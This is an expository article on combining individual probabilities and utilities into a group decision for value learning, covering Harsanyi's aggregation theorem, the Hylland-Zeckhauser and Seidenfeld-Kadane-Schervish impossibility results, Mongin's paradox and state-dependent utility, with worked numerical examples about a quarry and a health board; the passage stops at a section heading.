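# Aggregating probabilities and utilities across a population for value learning

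## Beliefs, utilities and what it means to combine them

Value learning is the attempt to infer what people want from their behaviour or judgments, so that a machine can act on it. AI safety researchers took up the idea because they doubted that anyone could write down human wishes as a complete list of rules. Most such machines would serve a whole population, whose members disagree about both what would be good and what will happen. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, attribute much of the disagreement in society to differing predictions, since everyone wants peace and prosperity but people hold very different views on how to achieve them.

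To act for everybody, the machine needs a rule that combines many people's wants and expectations into a single ranking of the options. Economists have studied such rules since the 1950s, mostly for governments and committees, but the mathematics is the same whoever applies it. In *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, Hänni (2023) lists an AI agent acting for a collection of humans as one possible application of the theorem, along with a family, a country and the European Union. Hänni also warns that it is far from obvious how, or whether, the theorem applies to quite a few of the listed cases.

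### States, outcomes and acts

A town owns a disused quarry and has to decide in autumn what to do with it. If the winter is wet, the quarry fills up and becomes a swimming lake. If the winter is dry, it stays empty and climbers can use the cliffs. The council could also level the site for a playing field, or pay to pipe water in or pump it out.

A *state* is one way the world might turn out that matters to the decision, here a wet winter or a dry one. An *outcome* is what people end up with, such as a lake, cliffs or a playing field. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it yields in each state.

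| Act | Wet winter | Dry winter |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the quarry open | lake | cliffs |
| Level it | playing field | playing field |
| Pipe water in | lake | lake |
| Pump water out | cliffs | cliffs |

Mara swims and has no use for cliffs. Tomas climbs and has no use for a lake. Let Mara's utilities be 1 for the lake, 0.6 for the playing field and 0 for the cliffs, and let Tomas's be 1 for the cliffs, 0.6 for the field and 0 for the lake. Suppose Mara puts the chance of a wet winter at 70%. Leaving the quarry open is then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7 to her. Levelling it is worth 0.6 whatever the weather, so she would rather leave it open. For a person with probability p and utility u, the general formula for an act f is

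EU(f) = the sum, over all states s, of p(s) × u(f(s)).

Someone who ranks acts by this number follows *subjective expected utility*. It is called "subjective" because p is the person's own probability, which may differ from other people's.

Numbers like Mara's can't be observed directly, so they have to be derived from preferences. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the two classic ways of doing this in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as they are in roulette, and derived only the utilities. Leonard Savage (1954) dealt with situations more like a horse race, where bettors form their own probabilities. He proved that if a person's ranking of acts obeys seven axioms, it determines both a unique probability and a utility. People therefore share the same probabilities in the first setting but typically have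 different ones in the second, and this difference matters a great deal when a decision has to satisfy more than one person.

The formula assumes *state-independent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome does not depend on the state in which it occurs. It uses one number for the lake, whether the winter was wet or dry. If Mara longed for a swim after a dry winter and hardly cared after a wet one, a single number for "lake" could not represent her preferences. Describing the outcomes more finely ("lake after a drought") can sometimes fix this.

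### What a utility number means

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, construct utilities from gambles, which gives Mara's 0.6 a definite meaning. Her best outcome (the lake) has utility 1 and her worst (the cliffs) has utility 0. The playing field has utility 0.6 if she is indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the lake and a 40% chance of the cliffs.

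The choice of endpoints was arbitrary, and with other endpoints every number changes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the conversion rule:

new utility = (new value of old top − new value of old bottom) × old utility + new value of old bottom.

If the lake now scores 30 and the cliffs 10, the field scores 20 × 0.6 + 10 = 22. Leaving the quarry open scores 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × 10 = 24, which is still higher. Every comparison Mara makes between acts stays the same, just as a warmer day is warmer in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. So her choices determine her utility function only up to its scale and zero point.

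Mara's and Tomas's utilities have no common unit. Multiplying all of his by ten leaves his choices the same, but a plain sum then counts him ten times as heavily. Somebody therefore has to decide on the weights, and watching Mara and Tomas choose among acts can't determine them. The numbers also reflect how a person feels about risk. Mara's 0.6 need not mean that the playing field would give her 60% of the pleasure of a lake, since she may simply dislike gambling. Mongin and Pivato point out that one could cube all of a person's (positive) expected utilities and still represent the same ranking of gambles. The usual numbers differ in that they keep the expected-utility formula intact, but this alone doesn't prove that they measure welfare or strength of desire.

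### One belief, different tastes

Economists use the *Pareto condition* as a minimal requirement on how a group's ranking reflects its members' preferences. In its weak form, the group must strictly prefer one act to another if every member does. In its strong form, the group must strictly prefer an act if at least one member does and no member prefers the alternative. Suppose the council will pipe water in and could also add a jetty. Mara wants the jetty and Tomas is indifferent. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer adding the jetty, but weak Pareto does not apply because Tomas has no strict preference. A companion condition, *Pareto indifference*, requires the group to be indifferent between two acts if every member is.

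Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, worked out what this modest demand implies. Suppose that every member ranks gambles by expected utility, that the group does so too, and that all of them use the same probabilities. If Pareto indifference also holds, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

group utility = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

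with a fixed weight a for each member and a constant b. Pareto indifference alone would allow negative weights. As Hänni notes, a group that ranked everything by the exact opposite of its members' total utility would still be indifferent whenever all of them were. Adding strong Pareto rules out that perverse case and lets one choose positive weights. The weights need not be equal, and they need not be unique either: if two members have identical utilities, only the sum of their two weights makes any difference.

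In the quarry example, suppose Mara and Tomas agree that a wet winter has a 70% chance. Leaving the quarry open is worth 0.7 to Mara and 0.3 to Tomas, and levelling it for a playing field is worth 0.6 to each. With weights of one half, the open quarry scores 0.5 and the playing field 0.6, so the town levels the quarry against Mara's wishes. Mara's weight would have to exceed three quarters for the town to leave it open. Averaging the utilities first gives 0.5 for the lake, 0.5 for the cliffs and 0.6 for the field, and applying the 70% afterwards gives the same scores. This is why aggregation is easy when people share a belief.

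The theorem follows mostly from geometry. Each option is a point whose coordinates are Mara's and Tomas's expected utilities, in that order. The lake is at (1, 0), the cliffs at (0, 1) and the playing field at (0.6, 0.6). If the council can also draw lots, with odds that everyone accepts, a fair coin toss between the lake and the cliffs gives the midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), and other odds give other points on the same straight line. The achievable points therefore form a *convex set*, meaning that the line segment between any two of them stays inside the set. In this example, the set is a filled triangle.

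If two options land on the same point, Mara and Tomas are each indifferent between them, so by Pareto indifference the group must be too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the point. The group also follows expected utility, so its utility for a coin toss between two options must be the average of its utilities for each, and for any other odds it must be the average weighted by those odds. A function on a convex set that treats mixtures this way has to be a flat plane over the drawing, and the equation of a flat plane is a weight times Mara's utility, plus a weight times Tomas's, plus a constant. Coulhon and Mongin (1989), in *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, prove the theorem along these lines. They also found Harsanyi's own proof faulty, though the result stands.

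A plane leaves no room for an equality bonus, and people tend to dislike this. Suppose the council could half-fill the quarry, leaving a pool below some usable cliffs, and that this is worth 0.5 to Mara and 0.5 to Tomas. The half-filled quarry is at the same point as the coin toss, so the group has to value the two equally. Now suppose the council, with equal weights, still adds 0.1 to any outcome that gives both residents the same utility. The half-filled quarry then scores 0.6 and the playing field 0.7. Consider a draw with a 48% chance of the lake, a 48% chance of the cliffs and a 4% chance of the playing field. Mara and Tomas each value the draw at 0.504, so both prefer it to the half-filled quarry. But the council scores the draw at 0.508, below the half-filled quarry's 0.6, so it picks the half-filled quarry.

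The blog post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies this kind of argument to a machine that acts for all of humanity. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such a machine should pursue what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) The post concludes that adding a term for equality to the machine's utility function risks making the machine choose something that every human being opposes. A commenter fairly replied that nobody has to like a theorem's conclusion; critics should be asked which premise they reject. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk mention some critics who accept the Pareto condition for outcomes that are certain but deny it for gambles, and others who deny that a group should follow expected utility at all. The second position has some intuitive appeal. With equal weights, the town must be indifferent between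 giving the swimmers their lake outright and tossing a coin for it, but many people would think the coin fairer.

### One taste, different beliefs

In the reverse of Harsanyi's case, the members of a group have the same utilities but different beliefs. This would happen if Ines, a swimmer with the same utilities as Mara, took Tomas's place. Mara still puts the chance of a wet winter at 70%, but Ines puts it at 40%. Leaving the quarry open then has an expected utility of 0.7 for Mara and 0.4 for Ines, compared with 0.6 for the playing field. Mara therefore prefers to leave the quarry open and Ines prefers the playing field, even though their utilities are the same.

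Here the group can keep the common utility function and average the probabilities. With equal weights the town's probability of a wet winter is 55%, the open quarry scores 0.55, and the town levels it. Mara's forecast would need a weight above two thirds to change the decision. Statisticians call this weighted average of probabilities a *linear pool*. When the members share a utility function, a linear pool never reverses a unanimous choice. The town's score for each act is the same weighted average of Mara's and Ines's scores, so if both of them score one act higher than another, the town does too.

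Mongin and Pivato recover both cases from a single piece of algebra. Start from a weighted sum of two people's expected utilities, with weights a and b, and look at what one state s contributes when the act yields outcome x there:

a × p₁(s) × u₁(x) + b × p₂(s) × u₂(x).

If the two people share the probability p, the sum factors into p(s) × [a × u₁(x) + b × u₂(x)], which is one belief times an averaged utility. If they share the utility u, it factors into [a × p₁(s) + b × p₂(s)] × u(x), which is an averaged belief times one utility.

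### Combining the two separately

*Separate aggregation* forms the group's probability from the individual probabilities alone, and the group's utility from the individual utilities alone. A designer has good practical reasons to want this, because one can check a forecast of rain against the weather and reward people who forecast well, but no comparable check exists for a liking for lakes. It therefore seems natural to aggregate beliefs and values by different procedures, then maximise expected utility with the two results.

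But if Mara and Tomas differ in both their beliefs and their utilities, the expression above has no common factor, so in general it can't be split into one number for the state and one for the outcome. Economists have used this fact to prove impossibility theorems.

A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that a sufficiently capable machine would avoid the difficulty. Such a machine would estimate probabilities better than any human, so it might act on what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. This brings back Harsanyi's case, but only by setting aside everybody's own beliefs. It also presupposes that the machine has already learned people's utilities separately from their beliefs, but behaviour depends on both. A resident who votes to leave the quarry open may be a swimmer who expects rain or a climber who expects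 a drought. A learner could not tell which from the vote alone, but it could if it also saw how the resident ranks piping water in against pumping it out.

Suppose Mara and Tomas want different things from the quarry and expect different winters. If the town averages their beliefs, averages their utilities and acts on the two averages, will it still choose what they both prefer?

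## Why averaging beliefs and utilities can overrule everyone

Averaging beliefs and utilities can overrule a unanimous choice, even in a group of two. Ann and Ben have to decide whether to go ahead with a project that yields outcome x in state 1 and outcome y in state 2. The status quo is worth 0 to each of them.

| | Chance of state 1 | Utility of x | Utility of y | Expected utility of the project |
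|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 10 | −20 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7 |
| Ben | 0.1 | −20 | 10 | 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7 |
| Averages | 0.5 | −5 | −5 | 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × (−5) = −5 |

Ann and Ben both want the project because each expects a gain of 7. A group that acts on the averages of their beliefs and utilities expects a loss of 5, so it keeps the status quo.

The loss comes from combinations of beliefs and utilities that nobody holds. Multiplying the average belief by the average utility produces four products, each with a weight of one quarter. Combining each person's belief with their own utilities gives 7 for both Ann and Ben. Combining each person's belief with the other's utilities gives −17 in both cases, which brings the mean of the four to −5. Someone who was 90% sure of state 1 and hated x would oppose the project, but nobody in the group has both that belief and that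 preference.

Finding out which of them is the better forecaster does not help. With equal weights on the utilities, x and y both have an average utility of −5, so the project scores −5 whatever belief the group adopts, even Ann's. Unequal weights on both beliefs and utilities can help. If Ann has a share w of the weight in both averages, the project scores 48 × (w − 0.5)² − 5, which is positive only when w is above about 0.82 or below about 0.18. So the project they both want goes ahead only if one of them has more than four fifths of the weight in both averages.

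The same thing can happen at the quarry. Mara, the swimmer, puts the chance of a wet winter at 70%. Suppose Tomas, the climber, puts it at 20%. Leaving the quarry open is then worth 0.7 to Mara and 0.8 to Tomas, so both prefer it to the playing field, which is worth 0.6 to each. Averaging their probabilities and utilities gives the open quarry a value of 0.5, so the town levels it.

Such reversals can occur even when beliefs are moderate and nobody dreads any of the outcomes. Howard Raiffa (1968) gave the classic version of the problem, with a decision maker consulting a panel of experts. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* adapts it to two people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the chance of state 1 at 20%, and Bob puts it at 70%. Option x gives Alice a utility of 10 in state 1 and 3 in state 2, while option y gives her 1 and 6. Bob gets 2 and 9 from x, and 9 and 2 from y. Both prefer y, Alice by an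 expected utility of 5.0 to 4.4 and Bob by 6.9 to 4.1. But if their probabilities and utilities are averaged, x comes out ahead by 6.0 to 4.45.

Mongin (2016) calls agreement of this kind *spurious unanimity* and argues that a group need not defer to it, whereas the impossibility theorems assume that it must. A group can respect unanimity about any one project if its weights are lopsided enough, but the theorems concern a group that must respect unanimity about every possible act, using the same probability and utility for all of them.

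### Rules that combine beliefs and utilities separately

A designer might suspect that the arithmetic mean is to blame and try a median, a geometric pool or something more elaborate. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, dealt with all such rules at once. They impose these conditions:

- The group follows subjective expected utility, as its members do.
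- The rule works for whatever beliefs and utilities the members happen to have.
- The group aggregates beliefs and utilities separately.
- If all members hold the same belief, the group holds it too.
- The group's choices satisfy weak Pareto.

Hylland and Zeckhauser prove that a rule can meet all of these conditions only if the group always adopts one member's beliefs, whatever the others believe. That member is a *probability dictator*.

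The difficulty is that the group uses a separate rule to set its belief before considering utilities. If that rule combines Ann's 0.9 and Ben's 0.1 into a number strictly between one third and two thirds, then given the utilities in the table, the group rejects the project however it weights their utilities. With a rule that produced 0.8, the group would accept the project if Ann's utility had more than 78% of the weight, but that rule too would fail for some project with different payoffs.

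A probability dictator is also not enough to satisfy everyone. If the group adopts Ann's belief but keeps equal weights on the utilities, the project still scores −5. So although the theorem is about beliefs, a group that meets its conditions can't make up for the dictatorship by sharing influence over values.

The theorem shows that every non-dictatorial rule fails for some combination of beliefs and utilities, but it left two possibilities open. The failing combination might be so unusual that it never occurs in the population at hand, or a rule that broke the separation, by letting the group's belief depend on what people want, might do better. Ten years later, Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish ruled out both possibilities for groups of two.

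### Two people who differ in both respects

Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish (1989), in *On the Shared Preferences of Two Bayesian Decision Makers*, consider two people who are Bayesian in the sense that they maximize subjective expected utility. The two people differ in their probabilities and in their utilities, but rank at least one pair of outcomes the same way. The group must satisfy weak Pareto and maximize expected utility itself. Only two group preferences meet these requirements, however the group arrives at its probability and utility. These are the *autocratic* preferences, in which the group adopts both the probability and the utility of one person and ignores the other.

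The proof can be given as a short numerical example. Dana and Eli run a health board that might get a hospital, a clinic or nothing. Both think the hospital is best and getting nothing is worst, so we give these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0. E is the event that the town grows, P is the probability of E, and U is the utility of the clinic.

| | P | U |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Eli | 0.3 | 0.4 |

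The board needs its own probability function P and utility function U. Weak Pareto requires the board to prefer the hospital to nothing, so U can use the same endpoints, 1 for the hospital and 0 for nothing.

Simple comparisons limit the board's P and U to ranges. A contract that delivers a hospital if the town grows and nothing otherwise is worth 0.1 to Dana and 0.3 to Eli. Both prefer it to a lottery with a 9% chance of a hospital, so the board must too, and its P is therefore above 0.09. Repeating the comparison with chances of 9.9%, 9.99% and so on shows that P is at least 0.1. Both people also prefer any lottery with a chance above 30% to the contract, so P is at most 0.3. Comparing the clinic with lotteries for a hospital shows that the board's U is between 0.1 and 0.4.

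On a graph with P on the horizontal axis and U on the vertical, the board's possible positions now form a rectangle. Dana is at the lower left corner and Eli is at the upper right. The averages, P = 0.2 and U = 0.25, are at the centre. So far, any point in the rectangle could be a compromise.

Now compare two plans. Whenever a plan fails to deliver the building it offers, the board gets nothing.

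| | If the town grows | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 80% chance of a clinic | 3.5% chance of a hospital |
| Plan B | 21.5% chance of a hospital | 20% chance of a clinic |

Dana values plan A at 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.035 = 0.0395 and plan B at 0.1 × 0.215 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.0395. Eli values each at 0.1205. Both are therefore indifferent. For a board with any P and U, the value of A minus the value of B is

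P × (0.8U − 0.215) + (1 − P) × (0.035 − 0.2U) = (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) − 0.015.

If plan A's chance of a hospital rises by 1 percentage point in both states, and its chance of nothing falls by the same amount, Dana and Eli both now strictly prefer A. The board must then strictly prefer A too, which requires (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25) to exceed 0.005. If the increase is only 0.1 points, the product must exceed 0.014. The board must prefer A however small the increase is, so the product must be at least 0.015.

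But inside the box, P is always within 0.1 of 0.2 and U is within 0.15 of 0.25, so the product is at most 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015. It reaches that value only if P and U are both as low as possible or both as high as possible, which puts the board at Dana's corner or at Eli's. On the graph, the points where the product equals 0.015 form a hyperbola whose two branches touch the box only at those corners, so every other point in the box is ruled out.

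The product is 0 at the centre of the box, so a board that uses the averages ranks plan B above plan A by 0.015. The board still picks B after the 1% sweetener, even though Dana and Eli both then prefer A.

The same failure occurs with any two such people. The argument requires only an event to which they give different probabilities and an outcome to which they give different utilities. The centre of the box is the midpoint of their views, and half the gap in belief times half the gap in utility replaces 0.015. If the person with the higher P has the lower U, the argument uses the upper left and lower right corners instead. If Dana and Eli agreed about the town's growth, however, the box would shrink to a line, and every point on it would be an acceptable compromise, as in Harsanyi's case.

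The proof requires a pair of outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, that both people rank the same way. If Eli wanted the exact opposite of everything Dana wanted, no such pair would exist. The board could then respect every act on which the two agreed without really compromising between them. For example, it could adopt Dana's utilities and a P of 0.08, which is further from Eli's 0.3 than Dana's own 0.1.

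The 1979 conclusion also follows quickly for two people. Suppose a separate rule adopts Ann's belief for some pair of beliefs. It must then adopt Ann's utility too, whatever she and Ben want. Because the rule for utilities does not depend on beliefs, it must still adopt Ann's utility when the beliefs change, and the group's belief must remain Ann's as well. Without separation, a group could follow Ann for some combinations of views and Ben for others, but it would still follow only one of them each time.

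How much this matters depends on how far people differ. If Dana and Eli's disagreements were each a tenth as large, the error in comparing the plans would be 0.00015 instead of 0.015. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves a general limit on such errors. A group's expected utility stays within ε/2 of a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities exactly when the group never ranks act A more than ε below act B if no member prefers B to A. For Dana and Eli, the averages score every plan within 0.015 of the mean of their two scores, so the board never places a plan that both favour more than 0.03 below its rival. A designer who can tolerate breaches of that size need worry less about the 1989 theorem than its wording suggests. The error is much larger for Ann and Ben because they disagree much more.

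### Why strong Pareto leaves nothing

Strong Pareto rules out the two corners that weak Pareto allows. Suppose the board adopts Dana's belief and utility. Dana is indifferent between the contract for a hospital if the town grows and a lottery with a 10% chance of a hospital, so the board is indifferent too. But Eli prefers the contract, so strong Pareto requires the board to prefer it strictly. If the board adopts Eli's belief and utility instead, the same conflict arises for a lottery with a 30% chance, because Eli is indifferent and Dana prefers the lottery. Strong Pareto also rules out the rest of the box, because it includes everything that weak Pareto demands, so no group preference satisfies it.

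One could let Eli break ties when Dana is indifferent between options. This rule satisfies strong Pareto, but it is not expected utility maximization, because it gives Eli's preferences some importance but less than any positive weight would. It would also give Eli very little say.

### Larger groups

*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) proves similar results from Savage's axioms for groups of any size. Mongin's later paper, *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, gives a simpler treatment in which an act may yield a lottery in each state, as the health board's plans do. In its example, an insurer who wants to sell a new kind of policy consults a panel of experts. The insurer doesn't know how to find out the experts' probabilities, and can only ask them to rank the possible versions of the policy and try to combine their rankings into one.

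Mongin's proof takes up the algebra that made aggregation easy when people shared a belief or a taste. By the same geometry as in Harsanyi's theorem, Pareto indifference makes the group's expected utility a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities. Choose one outcome and set everyone's utility for it at 0, so that the constant disappears. Then look at acts that yield x in state s and the zero outcome in every other state:

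p₀(s) × u₀(x) = a₁ × p₁(s) × u₁(x) + … + aₙ × pₙ(s) × uₙ(x),

where p₀ and u₀ belong to the group. An act that yields x in every state gives a second equation, u₀(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x). Putting this into the first and collecting terms gives

a₁ × [p₀(s) − p₁(s)] × u₁(x) + … + aₙ × [p₀(s) − pₙ(s)] × uₙ(x) = 0

for every state and every outcome.

Now suppose that the members' utilities are *affinely independent*, meaning that no member's utility function equals a weighted sum of the others' plus a constant. The terms then cannot cancel each other, so each must be zero. Any member whose weight a is not zero is therefore a probability dictator, meaning that the group's belief is that member's belief. If no two members share a belief, only one of them can have a nonzero weight, and that member's utility alone determines the group's utility.

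Similarly, if the members' probabilities are *linearly independent*, so that none is a weighted sum of the others (negative weights allowed), the group must have a *utility dictator*. Pareto indifference alone would also permit an inverse dictator, whose preferences the group reverses, but weak Pareto excludes that. Strong Pareto requires every weight to be positive. If utilities are independent, everyone must then have the same belief, and if probabilities are independent, everyone must have the same utility up to scale (or its exact reverse). Otherwise, no way of aggregating satisfies strong Pareto, not even a dictatorship.

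Mongin uses these independence conditions to express that people are diverse. Utilities are affinely independent exactly when, for each member, there are two lotteries between which only that member has a preference. In a group of two, the conditions require only that the beliefs differ and that the utilities be neither the same nor exact opposites. In bigger groups they are much more demanding. Three people's probabilities can't be linearly independent if there are only two states, since a third list of two numbers is always a weighted sum of two lists that differ. In general, there must be at least as many states as people. For utilities to be affinely independent, there must be more outcomes than people, so a model with a hundred outcomes can't satisfy this condition for a town of ten thousand. Savage's framework has infinitely many states, which allows any number of people to have linearly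 independent probabilities but doesn't guarantee that they do.

Without independence, genuine compromises can exist. Goodman found such cases in groups of three in 1988, and Mongin gives another example. Suppose Farah joins the health board, with P = 0.05 and U = 0.55. She thinks the town least likely to grow and values the clinic most. With equal weights, the averages for the three are P = 0.15 and U = 0.35, which no member holds. A board that uses these averages scores every plan at exactly the mean of its members' own scores. For example, Plan A scores 0.0395 for Dana, 0.1205 for Eli and 0.05525 for Farah. The mean is 0.07175, and the averages give 0.15 × 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.85 × 0.035 = 0.07175. Ranking plans by the mean of the members' scores satisfies even strong Pareto.

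This works because the members' beliefs and utilities are uncorrelated. The mean of the three products P × U is (0.01 + 0.12 + 0.0275) / 3 = 0.0525, which equals the product of the average belief and the average utility, 0.15 × 0.35. Farah's views offset the correlation between Dana's and Eli's. With Dana and Eli alone, the one who thinks growth more likely also likes the clinic more, and no pair of positive weights can remove a correlation between only two people.

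However, this compromise can reduce a member's influence simply because her preference is stronger, regardless of fairness. If Farah liked the clinic even more, with U = 0.7, equal weights would leave a correlation between beliefs and utilities. Removing it while keeping Dana's and Eli's weights equal would require reducing Farah's weight to four sevenths of theirs. Adding a third member also doesn't always help. If, throughout the group, whoever thought growth more likely also liked the clinic more, no positive weights would remove the correlation. The correlation also has to be zero for every combination of state and outcome. With ten states and ten outcomes, this gives 72 separate equations if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes.

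These cases show that some short statements of the result are too strong. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, summarise Mongin's theorem by saying that the Pareto condition is impossible to satisfy if people have different beliefs. But people with different beliefs and one shared utility can satisfy it with a linear pool, and Dana, Eli and Farah can satisfy it while differing in both beliefs and utilities. It is safer to say that a compromise depends on a coincidence in the population's views, which a designer can't count on. Kadane returned to the subject 25 years after the 1989 theorem in *Toward Rational Social Decisions* (Kadane and MacEachern, 2014), which concluded that attempts to extend Bayesian decision theory to more than one decision maker had generally been unsuccessful.

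### Comparison with Arrow's theorem

Mongin calls the dictatorship results "quasi-Arrovian", after the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow (1951) considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. He proved that only a dictatorship satisfies both weak Pareto and the requirement that the group's ranking of two options depend only on how individuals rank those two. The results Mongin describes resemble Arrow's but arise for different reasons.

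Metschl explains that Arrow's rules use only the order in which each person ranks the options, with no way to compare one person's gains with another's. Harsanyi's theorem avoids dictatorship by using utilities that carry more information than an order, which makes weighted sums possible. More information wouldn't help the board with Dana and Eli, because the box would still have only two usable points even if the board knew their exact probabilities and utilities and could compare their gains perfectly. The proof also doesn't use Arrow's requirement about pairs of options.

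The theorems also differ in scope. Arrow's theorem concerns a rule that must work for every possible set of rankings, and the same person is the dictator in every case. The 1979 theorem is similar, but it also requires beliefs and utilities to be aggregated separately, which limits the information the rule can use. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish need only one pair of people with one set of views, and Mongin likewise considers a single set of preferences. Their results therefore apply even to a machine that will only ever serve one known population.

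Arrow's theorem also requires less of the group's ranking, which need only be complete and consistent. If a group can fix a common scale for its members' utilities, it can produce such a ranking by adding up their expected utilities, each computed with that member's own belief. This ranking respects every unanimous preference, including Ann and Ben's preference for the project, which scores 7, the mean of their scores. It fails the requirements of the Bayesian theorems only because no single probability and utility can reproduce it. With equal weights, outcome x contributes (0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20)) / 2 = 3.5 to the group's score if it occurs in state 1, but (0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−20)) / 2 = −8.5 if it occurs in state 2. The group likes x in one state and dislikes it in the other, so it has no state-independent utility. The 1989 theorem assumes state-independent utilities throughout, as Schervish,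 Seidenfeld and Kadane point out in *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (1991).

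## What changes if utility may depend on the state

A group that adds up Ann's and Ben's expected utilities fails the conditions of the impossibility theorems only because its utility depends on the state. A designer could allow that, and many economists think real people's utilities depend on the state anyway. But state-independence also lets an observer infer people's beliefs from their choices, and without it the group's probability may no longer mean anything.

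### Many beliefs fit the same choices

Mara's choices depend only on the product of her probability of each state and her utility for the outcome there. If we halve her probability of a wet winter, from 0.7 to 0.35, and double her utility for every outcome after a wet winter, each product stays the same. The probabilities now add up to 0.65, so we divide both by 0.65, which gives 54% for wet and 46% for dry. Dividing by 0.65 scales every act's score by the same factor, so the ranking of her acts doesn't change.

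| | Chance of wet winter | Lake, field, cliffs if wet | Lake, field, cliffs if dry | Leave open | Level it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 70% | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Second version | 54% | 2, 1.2, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1.08 | 0.92 |

In the first version, Mara thinks a wet winter is likely. In the second, she thinks it only slightly more likely than a dry one, but she cares twice as much about what she gets after it. No choice among acts can distinguish the two. The same thing works for any probability p′ that rules out none of the states, if the utilities in state s are multiplied by p(s)/p′(s):

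p′(s) × u′(s, x) = p(s) × u(x).

Mara's choices therefore fit a 1% chance of a wet winter as well as they fit 70%.

Savage's theorem does not contradict this, because the probability it derives is unique only if the utility must be the same in every state. Savage's axioms require a person to rank the outcomes in the same order in every state, and choices can show that someone violates this. But Mara can rank the lake above the field and the field above the cliffs in every state and still care more about which one she gets in some states than in others. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin agrees with Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane that picking the state-independent utility in such a case is to some extent question-begging.

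### When the assumption is implausible

*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) describes a woman whose husband has Guillain-Barré syndrome, a neurological illness that has left him completely paralysed. She privately thinks he has a 10% chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. She will pay at most $10,000 for it, because a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers and they can spend it together. If a dollar were worth the same to her in both states, that price would mean she put his chance of recovery at 90%.

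A factor of 81 is extreme, but smaller factors also cause errors. If money were worth three times as much to her after a recovery, she would pay up to $75,000, and an observer who assumed state-independence would infer that her belief was 25% instead of 10%.

Describing the outcomes more finely does not help. If "money while he is paralysed" counts as a separate outcome, the theory requires her to rank acts that deliver it in the state where he has recovered. Paying her for an accurate forecast does not help either. Under a common scheme, where the payment falls with the square of the forecast's error, she would report 90% because that brings her more money in the state where she wants it. Tsakas argues that every such scheme fails, because two people can have different beliefs and still rank all acts alike. Choosing a report under a payment scheme amounts to choosing an act, so no scheme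 can give both of them a reason to tell the truth.

Some theorists see no problem in this, because every version of the woman's beliefs and utilities predicts the same choices. But people want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. Suppose the husband's employer will extend his contract only if his chance of recovery is above 80%, and relies on his wife's judgment of that chance. An employer who inferred her belief from the insurance would extend the contract by mistake.

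Savage discussed an earlier version of this example with the economist Robert Aumann and conceded that the problem was serious, but said he would live with it "until something better comes along". State-dependent utility has since become common in work on insurance and finance. *Risk aversion with two risks for state-dependent utilities* (2026) cites studies in which state-dependent utility explains investor behaviour that would seem irrational if preferences did not depend on the state.

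### How the compromises return

Ann's and Ben's choices are also consistent with both of them giving state 1 a 50% chance. Their utilities then have to account for the whole difference previously attributed to their beliefs.

| | Chance of state 1 | x, y in state 1 | x, y in state 2 | Expected utility of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.5 | 18, −36 | 2, −4 | 0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × (−4) = 7 |
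| Ben | 0.5 | −4, 2 | −36, 18 | 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 18 = 7 |
| Averages | 0.5 | 7, −17 | −17, 7 | 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × 7 = 7 |

Averaging beliefs and utilities separately now gives the project a score of 7, where the same procedure gave −5 before. Nobody's choices have changed.

An analyst can rewrite any population's preferences this way so that everyone has the same probability. The result is Harsanyi's case, in which any positive weights satisfy strong Pareto. Two people whose only option was to make one of them a dictator now have a continuum of compromises, one for each way of dividing the weight between them. Mongin proves that these weighted sums always satisfy the Pareto condition and that no other form of group preference does.

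But the 50% in the table does not represent anyone's belief, because the group would make the same choices with 90% or 3% if its utilities changed to match. Those utilities also vary with the state, although Ann's and Ben's own tastes do not. The sum gives Ann's tastes nine times the weight of Ben's in state 1, which she expects, and a ninth of their weight in state 2, so the group's apparent tastes partly reflect its members' beliefs. A council with such preferences could choose what to do with a quarry, but it could not say how likely a wet winter was, so it would have no forecast to check against the weather. For this reason, Mongin considers the escape unimpressive, writing that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

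### The 1991 theorem

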